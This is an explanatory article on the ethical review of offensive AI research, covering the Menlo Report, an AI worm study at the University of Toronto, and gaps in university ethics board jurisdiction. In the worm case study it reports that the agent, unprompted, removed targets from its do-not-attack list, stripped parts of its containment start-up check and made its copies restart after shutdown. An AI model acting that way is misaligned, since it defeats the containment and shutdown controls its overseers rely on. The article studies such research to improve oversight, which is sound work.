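# Ethical review of research that builds offensive AI capabilities

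## Offensive AI research and the Menlo principles

An offensive AI capability is the ability of an AI system to carry out harmful acts, such as breaking into computers, spreading between them or deceiving people. Some researchers deliberately build systems with such capabilities, for reasons they regard as defensive. In ethical review, other people judge whether the researchers should build the system, what precautions they should take and how much of the result they should publish. Most of the thinking behind this process comes from computer security, where practitioners have argued about attack tools since the 1990s. The main reference is the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of four principles for computing research.

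### Agents, prototypes and benchmarks

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software performs it and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. Many offensive agents are attempts to automate penetration testing, in which human specialists break into systems to find their weaknesses.

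Security practitioners have long used automated attack tools, but in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue that agents weaken three limits on those tools. The older tools had a known list of possible actions, the operator's settings confined their effects, and using them took skill. Nobody can predict exactly which actions an agent will take or how far the effects will reach, and people with little training can run one. Each of these changes has precedents. Metasploit, a standard toolkit, gave many more people access to working attacks while leaving the choice of target to the operator. Happe and colleagues worry that because all three limits weaken together, a strong limit in one place no longer makes up for a weak one elsewhere. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not count how many new attackers agents have created, but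 they do point to a ransomware operation in July 2026 that a language model performed from start to finish.

A proof of concept is a working prototype built to show that something can be done, even if slowly or unreliably. Some researchers build offensive ones to test defences before a criminal does, or to measure how much risk a new model brings. Others want to persuade doubters, following an older security tradition called full disclosure, whose supporters publish flaws to force defenders to act. Published papers mostly cite practical benefits. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers on AI agents for penetration testing. In 39, the stated benefit was easing a shortage of human testers or widening access to security testing. Only 8 cited preparing defenders.

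For the audit, Happe and Cito define an autonomous offensive prototype as a software system in which one or more language models drive a loop of perception and action that selects and executes offensive actions against a target. This excludes a chatbot that explains an attack to a human and a program that only generates attack code, because neither executes the attack. The definition does include an agent that waits for a person to approve each command, since the agent still proposes the attack and carries it out.

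They also exclude benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for scoring models, and other evaluations of capability. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. That exercise produced a finding about a model, whereas a prototype paper often produces software. Happe and Cito call such software "re-pointable", meaning that anyone who obtains it can aim it at a machine whose owner never agreed to be attacked. It can also improve without further work from its makers, since a user can swap in a newer model. According to Happe and colleagues, one existing penetration-testing agent became 16 to 25 times more successful with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025.

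The distinction is less clear in practice. To score a model on breaking into servers, an evaluator has to connect it to tools, and the resulting agent can act in unintended ways during the test, just as a prototype can. The exclusion makes sense for an audit of what researchers build and release, but would make less sense as a rule about what needs review.

Offensive AI research can cause harm from the experiment while the work is under way, for example when an agent reaches outside systems. It can also cause harm from publication, when other people later misuse what the research made known. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 security researchers, who located harm in both research activities and the publication of results. Containment, meaning the technical and organisational measures that keep a dangerous prototype inside its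 test environment, can prevent harm from the experiment but not harm from publication, because whoever downloads the code can leave the containment out. Offensive prototypes are dual use, meaning they can serve both protection and attack, though Happe and Cito found that safeguards in the 54 papers they examined mostly protected the experiment.

### From Belmont to Menlo

Rules for research on people grew out of medicine and its abuses. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, American researchers left poor Black men in the rural South untreated to observe the course of the disease, long after an effective treatment had become generally available. In 1974 the National Research Act created a national commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on human subjects. The commission deliberated monthly over nearly four years, held four days of intensive discussion at the Belmont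 Conference Center in February 1976, and published the Belmont Report on 18 April 1979.

The Belmont Report sets out three principles and gives each a practical application. Respect for persons leads to informed consent, beneficence to an assessment of risks and benefits, and justice to a fair selection of subjects. US health regulators turned these ideas into binding rules in 1981, and fifteen other federal departments and agencies adopted the core of those rules ten years later. University ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, do much of the daily work of reviewing research on people.

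Computing research fitted this system badly. Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally (2013), in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, compare it with a drug study, in which subjects come to the laboratory, read and sign a form, and give blood. The people at risk are mostly those who signed. A security experiment may reach millions of computers in seconds, and if it crashes them or exposes their contents, it harms users whom the researcher has never met and often cannot identify.

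The issue became pressing around 2009, when researchers disagreed about whether it was acceptable to infiltrate botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, in order to study them. A working group funded by the US Department of Homeland Security met over sixteen months, much of the time in Menlo Park, California, and named its report after the city. In December 2011 the department invited public comments on a first version in *Submission for Review and Comment* (2011). The final text followed in August 2012.

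*The Menlo Report* (Kenneally and Dittrich, 2012) kept the three Belmont principles and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. It argued that this principle had been implicit in beneficence but should be stated separately, because so many laws apply to computing research and they often conflict across borders. Under US regulations, review depends on whether a study has human subjects, which the law defines narrowly. The report proposed considering instead whether the research has "human-harming potential". A study of an agent that attacks a server has no human subject in the everyday sense, but it could harm people who depend on the server, so the report's test can cover research that the human-subjects test misses.

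### One case under the four principles

A hypothetical case shows how the principles apply. A university team builds an AI agent that breaks into servers without human guidance. The university's computing department lends the team twenty test servers that contain made-up data and are on a section of the campus network. The agent uses a language model that an outside company owns and runs on its own machines. The team plans to publish a paper and is considering releasing the code.

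Before applying any principle, the team has to identify its stakeholders, meaning anyone the research or its publication could help or harm. These include the computing department, the model company, the students and staff who use the rest of the network, and the makers of the software the test servers run. Less directly, they include defenders and criminals who might learn something from the paper. Bailey and colleagues also recommend looking at the relationships between these parties, since the party that can authorise an experiment is often not the one that would suffer from it.

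Respect for persons then requires the team to get informed consent from the computing department. Informed consent means that the department is told what will happen and what the risks are, understands what it is agreeing to, and decides voluntarily. Kenneally and Dittrich state that consent for one research purpose does not carry over to another. If the department lent the machines for a study of network traffic, it has not agreed to an autonomous attack on them. If one server holds real students' files, those students also have a say in whether the agent may read them. The team could ask each student, but it would be simpler to remove the files or leave that server out.

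Under the principle of beneficence, the team lists the probable harms and benefits for every stakeholder, reduces the harms where it can, and weighs the remaining harms against the benefit to society. Benefits to the researchers' own careers do not count. Kenneally and Dittrich do not require zero risk. They discuss a researcher who runs live malicious software on his own platform and might, despite several layers of protection, accidentally infect other people's computers. An ethics board should compare that risk with the infections and crashes that users face every day, and with the value of understanding the software. The standard is what a reasonable researcher would do, and researchers must disclose the risks themselves instead of waiting for a board to find them.

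For the server team, this means closing the agent's routes to the rest of the campus network and the open internet, except the connection it needs to reach its model. It also means asking whether the team could answer the research question as well with simulated machines as with real ones. Since precautions can fail, the team should list the people to notify if the agent gets out and decide before the first run what would make them stop the experiment.

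Beneficence also applies to publication, though the older advice fits this case less well. For a new software flaw, Bailey and colleagues suggest comparing how quickly attackers could exploit the information with how quickly defenders could act on it. Coordinated disclosure means telling the party that can fix a flaw first, and publishing after an agreed time. If the agent discovers a new flaw in one of the servers' programs, the team can do that. Disclosing the agent itself is harder, because no single company can issue a fix against a program that looks for whatever weakness is there. It is therefore unclear whom the team should tell, or what they should wait for before publishing.

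Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. The Belmont commission was troubled by researchers who picked welfare patients or prisoners because they were easy to recruit. Kenneally and Dittrich apply the same objection to computing researchers who target a population for convenience. Suppose the team decides that its twenty servers are too artificial. A small charity's neglected web server would be a more realistic target, but choosing it would be wrong precisely because the charity would probably never notice. Working with organisations that volunteer and understand the technical issues is acceptable, even if they are less typical. Fairness also matters when the team publishes. Attackers may use details of a flaw faster than software makers can repair it, and the users of the systems repaired last then bear the harm from knowledge that mostly benefits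 others.

The fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, has two applications. One is compliance, which means finding out which laws, contracts and policies govern the work and designing the study to respect them. The team would look at computer-crime law, the university's rules for using its network, and the terms on which the model company sells access. Permission from the computing department helps a good deal with the first two but not with the third. Where laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, Kenneally and Dittrich expect researchers to have an ethically defensible reason for what they do and to accept responsibility for it.

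Accountability, which Kenneally and Dittrich pair with transparency, means documenting the methods, the ethical evaluation and the results, and making them available "responsibly". Releasing the agent's code would let other scientists check the work, but it would also give the finished tool to anyone who wanted it. Kenneally and Dittrich make the form and extent of any release depend on the balance of risks and benefits, so the team must return to beneficence to settle its hardest question, which is what to release.

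### Criminals as stakeholders, and the report's standing today

Kenneally and Dittrich include criminals among the stakeholders listed above, under the heading of malicious actors. Considering them means working out what they would gain from published results, which can serve as a blueprint for attacks, and keeping that gain small. It does not mean that researchers owe criminals anything. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that putting helpful and hostile parties on one list may be confusing, and suggest drawing up two. For offensive AI, malicious actors may be the most useful entry in the Menlo Report. A team that thinks only about the owners of its test servers will conclude that everybody has consented and nobody is at risk. That may be true of the experiment, but it leaves out the people who could be attacked using the published results.

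Kenneally and Dittrich wanted to make ethical analysis and self-regulation more consistent, and they thought computing research would benefit from the oversight that ethics boards give to other fields, but they recommended no enforcement mechanism. Bailey and colleagues went a little further and pointed to the US biosafety committees that oversee work with pathogens. Those committees include more experts in the field than ethics boards do, review projects more often, and match containment to defined levels of danger. Bailey and colleagues saw a resemblance between pathogens and self-replicating malicious code, and said that a similar system for the riskiest computing research might eventually be possible, though they did not design one.

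The Menlo Report's official standing was never strong and has since weakened. It was never a policy statement of the Department of Homeland Security, and *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Schmitt et al., 2025) notes that the department has marked it as archived without naming a replacement. Researchers still use it, and its formal use is fairly recent. Hantke and colleagues reviewed 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and found no mention of it before 2022. By 2025, three of the four referred to it. That year USENIX, which runs one of them, encouraged authors to consider each Menlo principle for each stakeholder.

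Some people who use the report told Hantke and colleagues in interviews that it was not very "actionable" and too close to the problems of its own time. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) makes a narrower complaint, that the report does not explain how to manage the disclosure of vulnerabilities responsibly. That is a little harsh, since Kenneally and Dittrich do discuss who gains and who loses from disclosure, and the 2013 companion adds questions about timing and a vendor's past behaviour. But neither document gives a procedure. The complaint that the report is dated matters more for offensive AI. The working group had botnets in mind, and a patient analyst can usually work out from a botnet's code what it will do. Nobody can predict an AI agent's next action from its code in that way, so a team trying to list the agent's probable harms has less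 to go on than Kenneally and Dittrich assumed.

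## A case in full: the AI worm built at the University of Toronto

In June 2026 a team led by Nicolas Papernot, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Toronto, published a study of an AI agent that copies itself from computer to computer. The team had to contain a program whose actions it could not predict and decide how much to tell the public. The study is a useful case for thinking about ethical review because the researchers explained many of their choices and reported several things that went wrong.

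### The question and the results

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads between machines without human help. In 2017, the WannaCry worm infected more than 300,000 machines in 150 countries, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). WannaCry relied on one flaw in Windows, so repairing that flaw protected a machine. A worm directed by an AI model could look for a different weakness on each machine, so no single repair would stop it.

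Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their most capable models on their own computers, where they can refuse requests and cut off users. They have no such control over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many experts assumed that open-weight models were too weak to drive a worm. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested that assumption with a small open-weight model. If it was wrong, the companies' safeguards would do nothing to stop a worm that ran on such a model.

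The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices such as cameras. In each of 15 runs, they launched one copy of the agent and left it alone for seven days. On average, the agent and its copies took full control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and got a new copy running on 20.4 (62%). TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* gives 73.8% instead of 70%, which does not fit the average of 23.1 machines. Reaching half the network took about five days. Older worms spread much faster, and Guan and colleagues note that the slow pace would give defenders longer to respond, though they expect it to quicken as models and hardware improve.

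The agent gained full control in 44% of single attempts, but later copies could try again where earlier ones had failed. Three of the machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given published information about those flaws, the agent succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Because the agent could change its own code, the researchers inspected the machines directly as well as checking its logs.

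The researchers acknowledged that the conditions favoured the agent. Every machine had at least one known weakness, none ran antivirus software or other active defences, and every machine could reach every other. The researchers were testing whether the agent could reason about weaknesses, not whether it could find rare ones or escape notice.

The experiments only partly tested the team's claim that each new infection would cost the attacker nothing because the worm would run its model on the machines it captured. In the 15 runs, the model ran on the laboratory's own processors because the team had too few to do otherwise. In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent full access to a captured machine from the start, and it set up the model in 22 of 32 attempts. The results give some support to both the worm's ability to spread and its ability to set up the model on a captured machine,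 but neither experiment tested the two together.

### Containment, and what went wrong

The agent's goal was to gain full control of the virtual machines, which might let it switch off any safeguard inside them. The researchers therefore put the main barriers on the physical computers that hosted the virtual machines. These barriers blocked traffic to the outside world, and when the agent tried to download something from the internet, it received a copy that the team had stored in advance. Other software checked continuously that the barriers were in place. A further check was meant to stop the agent from starting outside the laboratory, in case a researcher launched it on the wrong computer.

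This caution was justified. The agent's code included a list of machines it was not to attack, and at times the agent deleted a machine from the list when it was about to target it. Several times it also removed part of the start-up check. Nobody had told it to do either. The outer barriers held, and the researchers observed no escape.

The researchers also made mistakes. In one run they accidentally packed a file of administrator passwords for the test network with the agent, which found the passwords and spread far faster than usual. They tried to stop the copies by hand but missed one, and it began spreading again. They left this run out of their main results and described it in an appendix. The passwords worked only inside the test network, so the accident did not threaten outside systems. But it happened to a team that had thought hard about containment, and a less careful team could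 easily do worse. A review after the experiments also found a small gap in the barriers between the virtual machines and their hosts, which the researchers rated low in severity.

The researchers considered their precautions sufficient for this prototype but expect stronger models to need more. They recommend that experts review the containment of such experiments separately from their scientific merit, with minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown. They also found that such research required new institutional procedures.

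### The ethics statement

Papernot wrote an ethics statement that appears before the paper's introduction, and the team answered common questions about the project on its website. The stakeholders include almost everyone who depends on a networked computer. Guan and colleagues mention water supplies, health care and the financial system among the systems at risk from a future worm. Governments, companies, researchers and individuals could use the findings to prepare. Criminals and state hackers are also stakeholders in the Menlo Report's sense, because they could use the findings too.

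The team says the main benefit is knowledge that defenders lacked. Public debate had focused on the most powerful models and dismissed small ones, and if that was a mistake, it could lead to bad policy. The main risk is that publication might help someone build a real worm. Guan and colleagues concluded that the benefits outweighed this risk, especially given their precautions, but they do not estimate the size of either in the answers on their website.

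As a precaution, the researchers designed the agent without tools or instructions for hiding its activity. This makes the prototype less useful to a criminal and leaves traces that security staff can look for. The researchers concede that a future attacker could add concealment. Omitting a capability also did not guarantee that the agent would lack it. In two runs the agent arranged, unprompted, for its copies to restart after someone shut them down, although the team had deliberately not built that capability. The researchers removed these arrangements when they appeared.

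Before publication, the team shared its findings with what it calls the "appropriate national science, security and defence bodies" and asked Canadian authorities how to disclose them without making attackers more capable. It also worked with the university's research and information security offices. Consulting the government was sensible because no single company can fix the threat. But in the website answers, the team does not name the government bodies, report their advice or explain whether anyone could have stopped the project, so readers can tell little about how thorough the consultation was. Defence Research and Development Canada, a federal agency, was a partner in one of the grants that supported the research, so it was not disinterested if it was among the bodies consulted.

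According to the University of Toronto, the researchers then scrutinized the paper carefully before publication to remove information that could help attackers. They withheld the model's name and much of the agent's design, but kept an outline of the design and a description of the test network so that other scientists could assess their claims. They decided not to release the code publicly. Instead, they planned managed access, which means giving code, data or details only to vetted people. Qualified researchers would apply through the university and use the code for defensive research.

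In June 2026 the team and the university were still setting up that vetting process. The paper was a preprint, and Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* (2026) reported on 25 June that it had not yet been peer reviewed. Papernot mentioned neither a reviewed version nor an access scheme in an October interview with the news agency AFP, published in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), so both may still be pending.

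### The argument against silence

Guan and colleagues write that "not disclosing these findings would be unethical", and they give two reasons. The security community needs to know about the threat before it can build countermeasures. Similar research is also probably under way elsewhere, including among criminals and state hackers, so withholding the findings would mostly keep defenders uninformed.

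The case for publishing depends heavily on the second reason, which implies that publication adds little to the harm that would have happened anyway. The team offers no direct evidence for this reason on its website, though some people in the industry find it plausible. Mike Wilkes, the chief information security officer at Aikido Security, told TechTarget that if a defender has had this idea, an attacker has presumably started work on it too. Trevor Horwitz, who holds the same post at the security company TrustNet, was less sure that a similar worm would appear soon, and expected attackers to use AI first for separate parts of an attack. If Horwitz is right, defenders had more time than the team feared, and a delay in publishing would have harmed them less.

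The argument also starts from findings that already existed. It may show that the researchers had to disclose them, but a reviewer deciding whether to let them build the worm would have needed a different argument. Papernot's, as the University of Toronto reports it, is that it was "imperative" to understand the threat in a controlled academic setting before bad actors worked it out.

In the October interview, Papernot told AFP that researchers learn about real security incidents only what AI developers choose to release, so they have to do a lot of work to understand a threat before they can develop countermeasures. Papernot therefore wants governments to make incident reporting mandatory, and also recommends testing new models offline at first and creating an international body to set standards for training and containment. If researchers build offensive prototypes partly because they lack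 information, better incident reporting might make some of those prototypes unnecessary.

### Reactions

Most of the experts journalists approached discussed how dangerous the worm was, and few discussed whether the team should have built it. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, quoted Gary McGraw, head of the nonprofit Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, as calling it "bigger than Mythos", the Anthropic model that had alarmed security teams that spring. He said this was because ordinary open-weight models had become good enough to direct a worm. Tom Vazdar, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at the Open Institute of Technology, told Live Science that if one weakness were repaired, such a worm would just look for another.

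In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie called the study a "wake-up call" but added that AI can also help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Lie is a computer scientist at the same university and had given the team feedback on the manuscript, so his opinion was not entirely independent.

Others doubted that the result would carry over to real networks. Michael Agee, an adjunct professor of information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that it was "at best a lab-based proof of concept" and that even basic monitoring could have flagged some of the agent's behaviour. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Goldman much the same, adding that moving large model files around a network would create unusual traffic. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the security company Irregular, said in The Star that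 AI systems are often clumsy and can trigger defences by doing strange things.

O'Reilly and Lahav both run security companies, which tend to benefit when customers are worried, so their restraint is worth taking seriously. Neither dismissed the threat, and both expected AI attackers to improve. Their doubts were mostly about defences that the team said it had left out of its test.

Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, gave the clearest defence of the project. He told Live Science that academics ought to study a legitimate threat like this in a controlled environment before malicious actors build it elsewhere. But he criticised the publicity for claiming that the worm could target almost any device. He called that claim "technically correct and emotionally misleading", because any device with vulnerable software has always been open to attack. In its announcement,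 the university had told readers that every online device was a potential target.

The journalist James Ball was more uneasy about the worm in *This AI worm just rewrote its own rules* (2026), an episode of the podcast Smashing Security with the security commentator Graham Cluley. The containment did little to reassure him, because the idea was now public and the parts already existed. He guessed that an amateur could probably assemble something similar, though he later said that doing so without getting caught would take considerable resources and skill. Cluley wondered who else might be inspired to try. Ball's guess was casual, and the university maintains that building such a worm still demands technical expertise. But he had noticed a real limit of the team's precautions, since removing details from a paper cannot hide that the worm works.

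How useful that fact is to an attacker depends on how surprising it was. Cheek (2026), in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, called the worm a confirmation rather than a breakthrough. In October Anthropic warned that small models might be only months away from copying themselves onto household devices. Papernot was not surprised, and told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*, that Anthropic's new finding was that such a model does not need one powerful machine. The warning supports the team's belief that others would soon study the same threat, but Anthropic is an AI developer, so its interest is weak evidence of what criminals were doing in June.

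### Questions for reviewers

The team consulted university offices and government bodies, but who should have had the authority to approve or refuse the project, and what would they have needed to know? Should someone outside the team have inspected the containment before the first run? When the agent began to remove its own restrictions, should the experiments have stopped until an outsider had inspected the containment? The researchers attacked only their own machines, but a copy of the worm would be used on other people's computers. Did they need anyone else's agreement?

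A reviewer would also have to ask whether the team needed a complete worm to make its point, or whether testing the abilities separately would have persuaded policymakers. The reviewer would also need to ask how much success against 33 weak, undefended machines can reveal about a company that defends itself, and who can check the result if the public paper leaves out the model and much of the design.

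Whom should researchers warn first when no single party can fix the problem, and how long should they wait before publishing? Would a short announcement have alerted defenders just as well and given attackers less to work with? If managed access is part of the case for publishing, must it be ready when the paper comes out, and who decides which applicants qualify?

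## Why university ethics boards often do not review this research

In the United States, university ethics boards have power only over research with human subjects. They can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and they can halt work that causes unexpected serious harm to the subjects. Projects like the Toronto worm, in which an agent attacks laboratory machines, usually have no human subjects.

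### The definition, step by step

The current definition of a human subject is in section 46.102 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects*. It covers a living individual if a researcher obtains information or biological samples "through intervention or interaction with the individual" and then studies them. It also covers a living individual if a researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information or samples that identify that person.

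In the earlier hypothetical, a team's agent breaks into twenty borrowed servers full of made-up data. A board would first ask whether the project is research. It is, because the rule covers any systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge and expressly includes development and testing.

The board would then check whether the team collects information about any living individual. The team records which servers the agent entered and how long it took, which is information about software. The team collects no information about the staff who lent the servers.

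The team also does not intervene or interact with anyone. Intervention includes manipulating a subject's environment for research purposes. The agent manipulates the servers, but nobody uses them, so they are hardly part of anyone's environment. Interaction means communication or personal contact, and the agent contacts no one. The research does not meet the second part of the definition either, because the made-up files contain no real person's private information.

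The board therefore has no jurisdiction, and at no step did it have to ask how dangerous the agent was.

Small changes to the experiment would make it research on human subjects. If one server held real students' files and the agent copied them to the team, the team would have obtained identifiable private information. If the agent sent deceptive emails to staff and the team studied who replied, a board would probably treat the emails as the researchers' own communication with those people. Boards are therefore likely to see studies in which an AI deceives people, but may not see studies in which an agent breaks into machines. Even a questionnaire about passwords counts as research on human subjects, although the rule exempts many harmless questionnaires from most of its requirements.

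The federal rule applies only to research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that American universities generally require board approval for other research on people as well. This extends review to research with other funders but does not change the definition of research on people. In *Research Involving Human Participants*, for example, the University of Minnesota tells its board to follow the federal regulations.

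The gap also exists outside the United States. In Singapore, Nanyang Technological University's *What Is a Human Subject* repeats the American definition almost word for word, with "human biological materials" in place of "biospecimens". The server team would fall outside it for the same reasons. One university does not represent a whole country, and practice elsewhere varies a good deal. Sri Ramulu and colleagues report that some researchers outside the United States have no board to ask, and that review may be up to the researcher or depend on who funds the work.

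### Why misuse does not count

If the students' files stayed on the server, the board would review the project and check that the team protects the students' privacy and that the risks to them are reasonable. It would probably not consider what criminals might do with the published agent, because under Section 46.111(a)(2) boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

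The rule gives an effect on public policy as its example, and there is a good case for the restriction. Without it, a board could block a study of policing because its members disliked the laws that might follow. But a criminal who runs a published agent is also applying knowledge gained in the research. Even if an attack in the week after publication is not a long-range effect, the rule gives boards little basis for considering it, because the same paragraph asks them to weigh "risks to subjects", and the victims were never subjects.

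The paragraph also treats benefits and harms unequally. It tells boards to count the importance of the knowledge a study is likely to produce as a reason for approving it. A board that followed the text closely would count what defenders could learn from an offensive agent in the study's favor and ignore what attackers could learn.

*The Menlo Report* takes the opposite position on both points. Its test is whether research could harm humans, not whether it studies them, and it counts misuse of the results as a harm. It also argues that the existing definition is broader than many people assume, because a subject's environment could include a computer or an automated home appliance. On that reading, releasing an agent on a network that people use could count as an intervention if the researchers also obtained information about those people. Running the agent in an isolated laboratory would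 still not count.

The US government did not adopt the broader test when it rewrote the rule in 2017, five years after the Menlo Report. The new text added biological samples to the definition but still based it on the individuals a researcher studies. The government may have been cautious partly because the Menlo test is hard to apply. Much ordinary computing research could harm someone, and the Menlo Report gives examples, such as medical devices and industrial controllers, without stating how much potential for harm should trigger a review.

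### The Minnesota study

A dispute over Linux shows how much contact with people a study can involve without a board treating it as research on human subjects. The kernel, the core of the free operating system Linux, runs on a large share of the world's computers. Anyone can propose a change to it, known as a patch, and experienced developers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to find out whether an attacker could hide a new security flaw inside a patch that seemed to fix a small problem, which they called a "hypocrite commit". The study did not involve AI, but as in much offensive AI research, the researchers tried out an attack in order to improve defences against it.

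The researchers sent patches under false identities in August 2020, according to a timeline that Machek (2021) quoted on the kernel developers' mailing list. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted their paper, later examined the patches and said in a public statement that there were five, sent from two anonymous email addresses (IEEE S&P, 2021). One was unrelated to the study and was sent by accident. Another was valid, and the developers accepted it. The other three contained flaws, and the developers rejected them, though not necessarily because they had noticed the flaws. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board also found that none of the buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

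The conference's four reviewers placed the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One of them briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, which nobody pursued. In November 2020 the researchers posted the paper's abstract on Twitter, and a group of security professionals and academics wrote to the conference chairs. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they argued that the researchers had experimented on human subjects, the open-source developers. The chairs asked the researchers to consult their university's board. The board found that the study was not human-subjects research, and the chairs kept the paper in the programme.

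It is hard to say whether the board was right. The researchers wrote to the maintainers, who were living people, and studied what happened next, which looks like interaction. But they were arguably gathering information about a project's review process, not about individual maintainers. The IEEE programme committee debated the point at length without settling it, but had "no doubt" that the study had violated the autonomy of people affected by it. This supports the Menlo approach, because the committee could reach an ethical judgement without first deciding whether anyone was a human subject.

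The committee also concluded that the board had received too little detail about the experiments, so the case is an imperfect test of the definition. A better-informed board might have decided differently, but too late to protect the maintainers, because the patches had gone out months earlier. Wheeler (2021), writing to a security mailing list, objected that the researchers had experimented on people before consulting the board and that the board "approved" the experiment anyway. The board had actually found that the study was outside its remit, but the chairs relied on that finding when they kept the paper, so it had much the same effect as an approval.

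In April 2021 an unrelated project by the same group drew public attention back to the paper, and the kernel developers banned the whole university from contributing. In *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (University of Minnesota, 2021), the computer science department's leaders said they had learned the details of the research that day, and they suspended it. Three days later the researchers apologised "unconditionally" in *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021).

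The IEEE committee then decided that the paper did not follow the Menlo Report's guidelines. It thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have been at least as good scientifically and much less likely to cause harm. It also found that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims. The chairs were planning a vote on whether to retract the paper when the researchers withdrew it. By 9 May, the department had called the project "inappropriately designed" in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

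People disagreed about who should have reviewed the study. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, told Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021) that he "was not happy" to learn afterwards that he had been part of an experiment. Michael Oakes, the university's incoming interim head of research, agreed that the researchers should have asked Linux for permission. But Oakes, who had led ethics boards for 20 years, thought it misguided to apply the boards' procedures to computing experiments, and wanted university departments to oversee such work. The Linux advisory board recommended that the university review patches internally before researchers submit them, according to *The TAB report on the UMN affair*. IEEE S&P said that researchers should always get an ethics board's ruling before they start, but that the ruling may not be enough,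 and it set up its own ethics committee.

Oakes had a point, because a computer science department is far more likely than a general board to understand what a patch can do. But Minnesota's department had not effectively overseen this study, and its leaders did not learn the details until about five months after the abstract drew public complaints. A department also has to judge its own colleagues, whereas a US ethics board must include at least one member from outside the university and must bar members with conflicting interests from reviewing a project.

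### Do boards know enough?

Encore, a project to measure internet censorship published in 2015, is another disputed study that helps to distinguish a board's lack of jurisdiction from its lack of expertise. The researchers arranged for participating websites to run a script in visitors' browsers without the visitors' knowledge. The script tried to load pages that a government might block and reported whether it had succeeded. The researchers collected data from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, including some where requesting a banned page can attract the attention of the security services.

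The researchers approached the boards of two leading American universities. Both declined to review the project formally, saying that it was not human-subjects research and did not collect or analyse personally identifiable information. Macnish and van der Ham (2020), in *Ethics in cybersecurity research and practice*, call this surprising and take it as evidence of poor ethical awareness among boards as well as computer scientists. It may equally be evidence that the rule is narrow, since a board of network engineers could have applied the same definition and reached the same decision.

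A comment from Princeton's research integrity office is better evidence that reviewers lacked relevant knowledge. The office noted that users already have little control over what their browsers load, and the researchers argued that visitors could therefore reasonably deny responsibility. Macnish and van der Ham reply that security services in totalitarian states may prefer to imprison innocent people than take a chance. A reviewer needed to know something about both web traffic and how repressive governments treat suspects to see that problem.

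As in the Minnesota case, the conference that published Encore gave weight to the boards' involvement. It said it would have rejected the paper unread if the researchers had not approached their boards or if the boards had found the work unethical. The boards "did not flag the research as unethical", although they had declined to examine it.

Most other evidence on boards' expertise is informed opinion. The Menlo Report warned in 2012 that boards with little knowledge of computing might wrongly exempt risky projects or give them only a shortened review. IEEE S&P said that questions such as how to disclose a vulnerability may be "completely unfamiliar" to boards. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite several earlier works that make the same point. These sources agree, but none measures how often boards misjudge security projects. Macnish and van der Ham acknowledge that judging boards across countries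 would take a systematic study.

The federal rule does little to ensure that a board understands this research. A board needs at least five members, including one scientist and one person whose main concerns lie outside science, and together they must be qualified to review the kinds of research their institution commonly does. A board at a university with few security researchers could meet this standard without a member who understands AI agents. It may invite outside specialists, who cannot vote, but it has no reason to do so if it finds that a study involves no human subjects.

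### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to widen the range of research that boards review. US funding agencies could do this without a new definition, because section 46.101(d) lets the head of a department apply some or all of the rule to research that it does not otherwise cover. An agency could therefore require board review for any grant that pays for an offensive agent, and a university could do the same through its own policy. But wider review would achieve little unless boards also changed their criteria. The ordinary criteria weigh risks to research subjects, which these projects do not have, and leave out misuse.

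In 2023, Reidsma and colleagues proposed what Hantke and colleagues describe as a common guideline for disclosing vulnerabilities, written as self-assessment questions that ethics boards could adopt directly. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, it also covers unintended consequences and whether researchers should do the work at all. This is probably the easiest remedy to adopt, but it is better suited to flaws that an AI agent finds in someone's software than to the risks posed by the agent itself, which no single company can fix. Self-assessment also depends on what researchers notice and choose to report. In the Minnesota case, the IEEE committee concluded that the university's board had received too little detail.

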